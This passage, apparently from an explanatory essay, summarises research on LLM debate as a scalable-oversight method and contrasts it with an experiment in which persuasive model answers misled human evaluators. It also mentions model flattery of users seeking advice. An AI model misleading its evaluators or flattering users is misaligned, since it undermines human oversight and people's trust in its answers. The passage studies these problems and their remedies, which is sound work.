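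In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for opposite answers to questions from the same collection as Wen and colleagues' reading task. The judges couldn't see the text. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with a debate and 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, whereas persuasion misled evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The results differed because each debater had an opponent with a reason to point out its errors. However, reading a debate takes longer than reading one answer, and these questions had a correct answer in a text that the debaters could quote. When a user asks whether to leave a job, there is no such text, and a second model can at most make the first one's flattery easier to notice.
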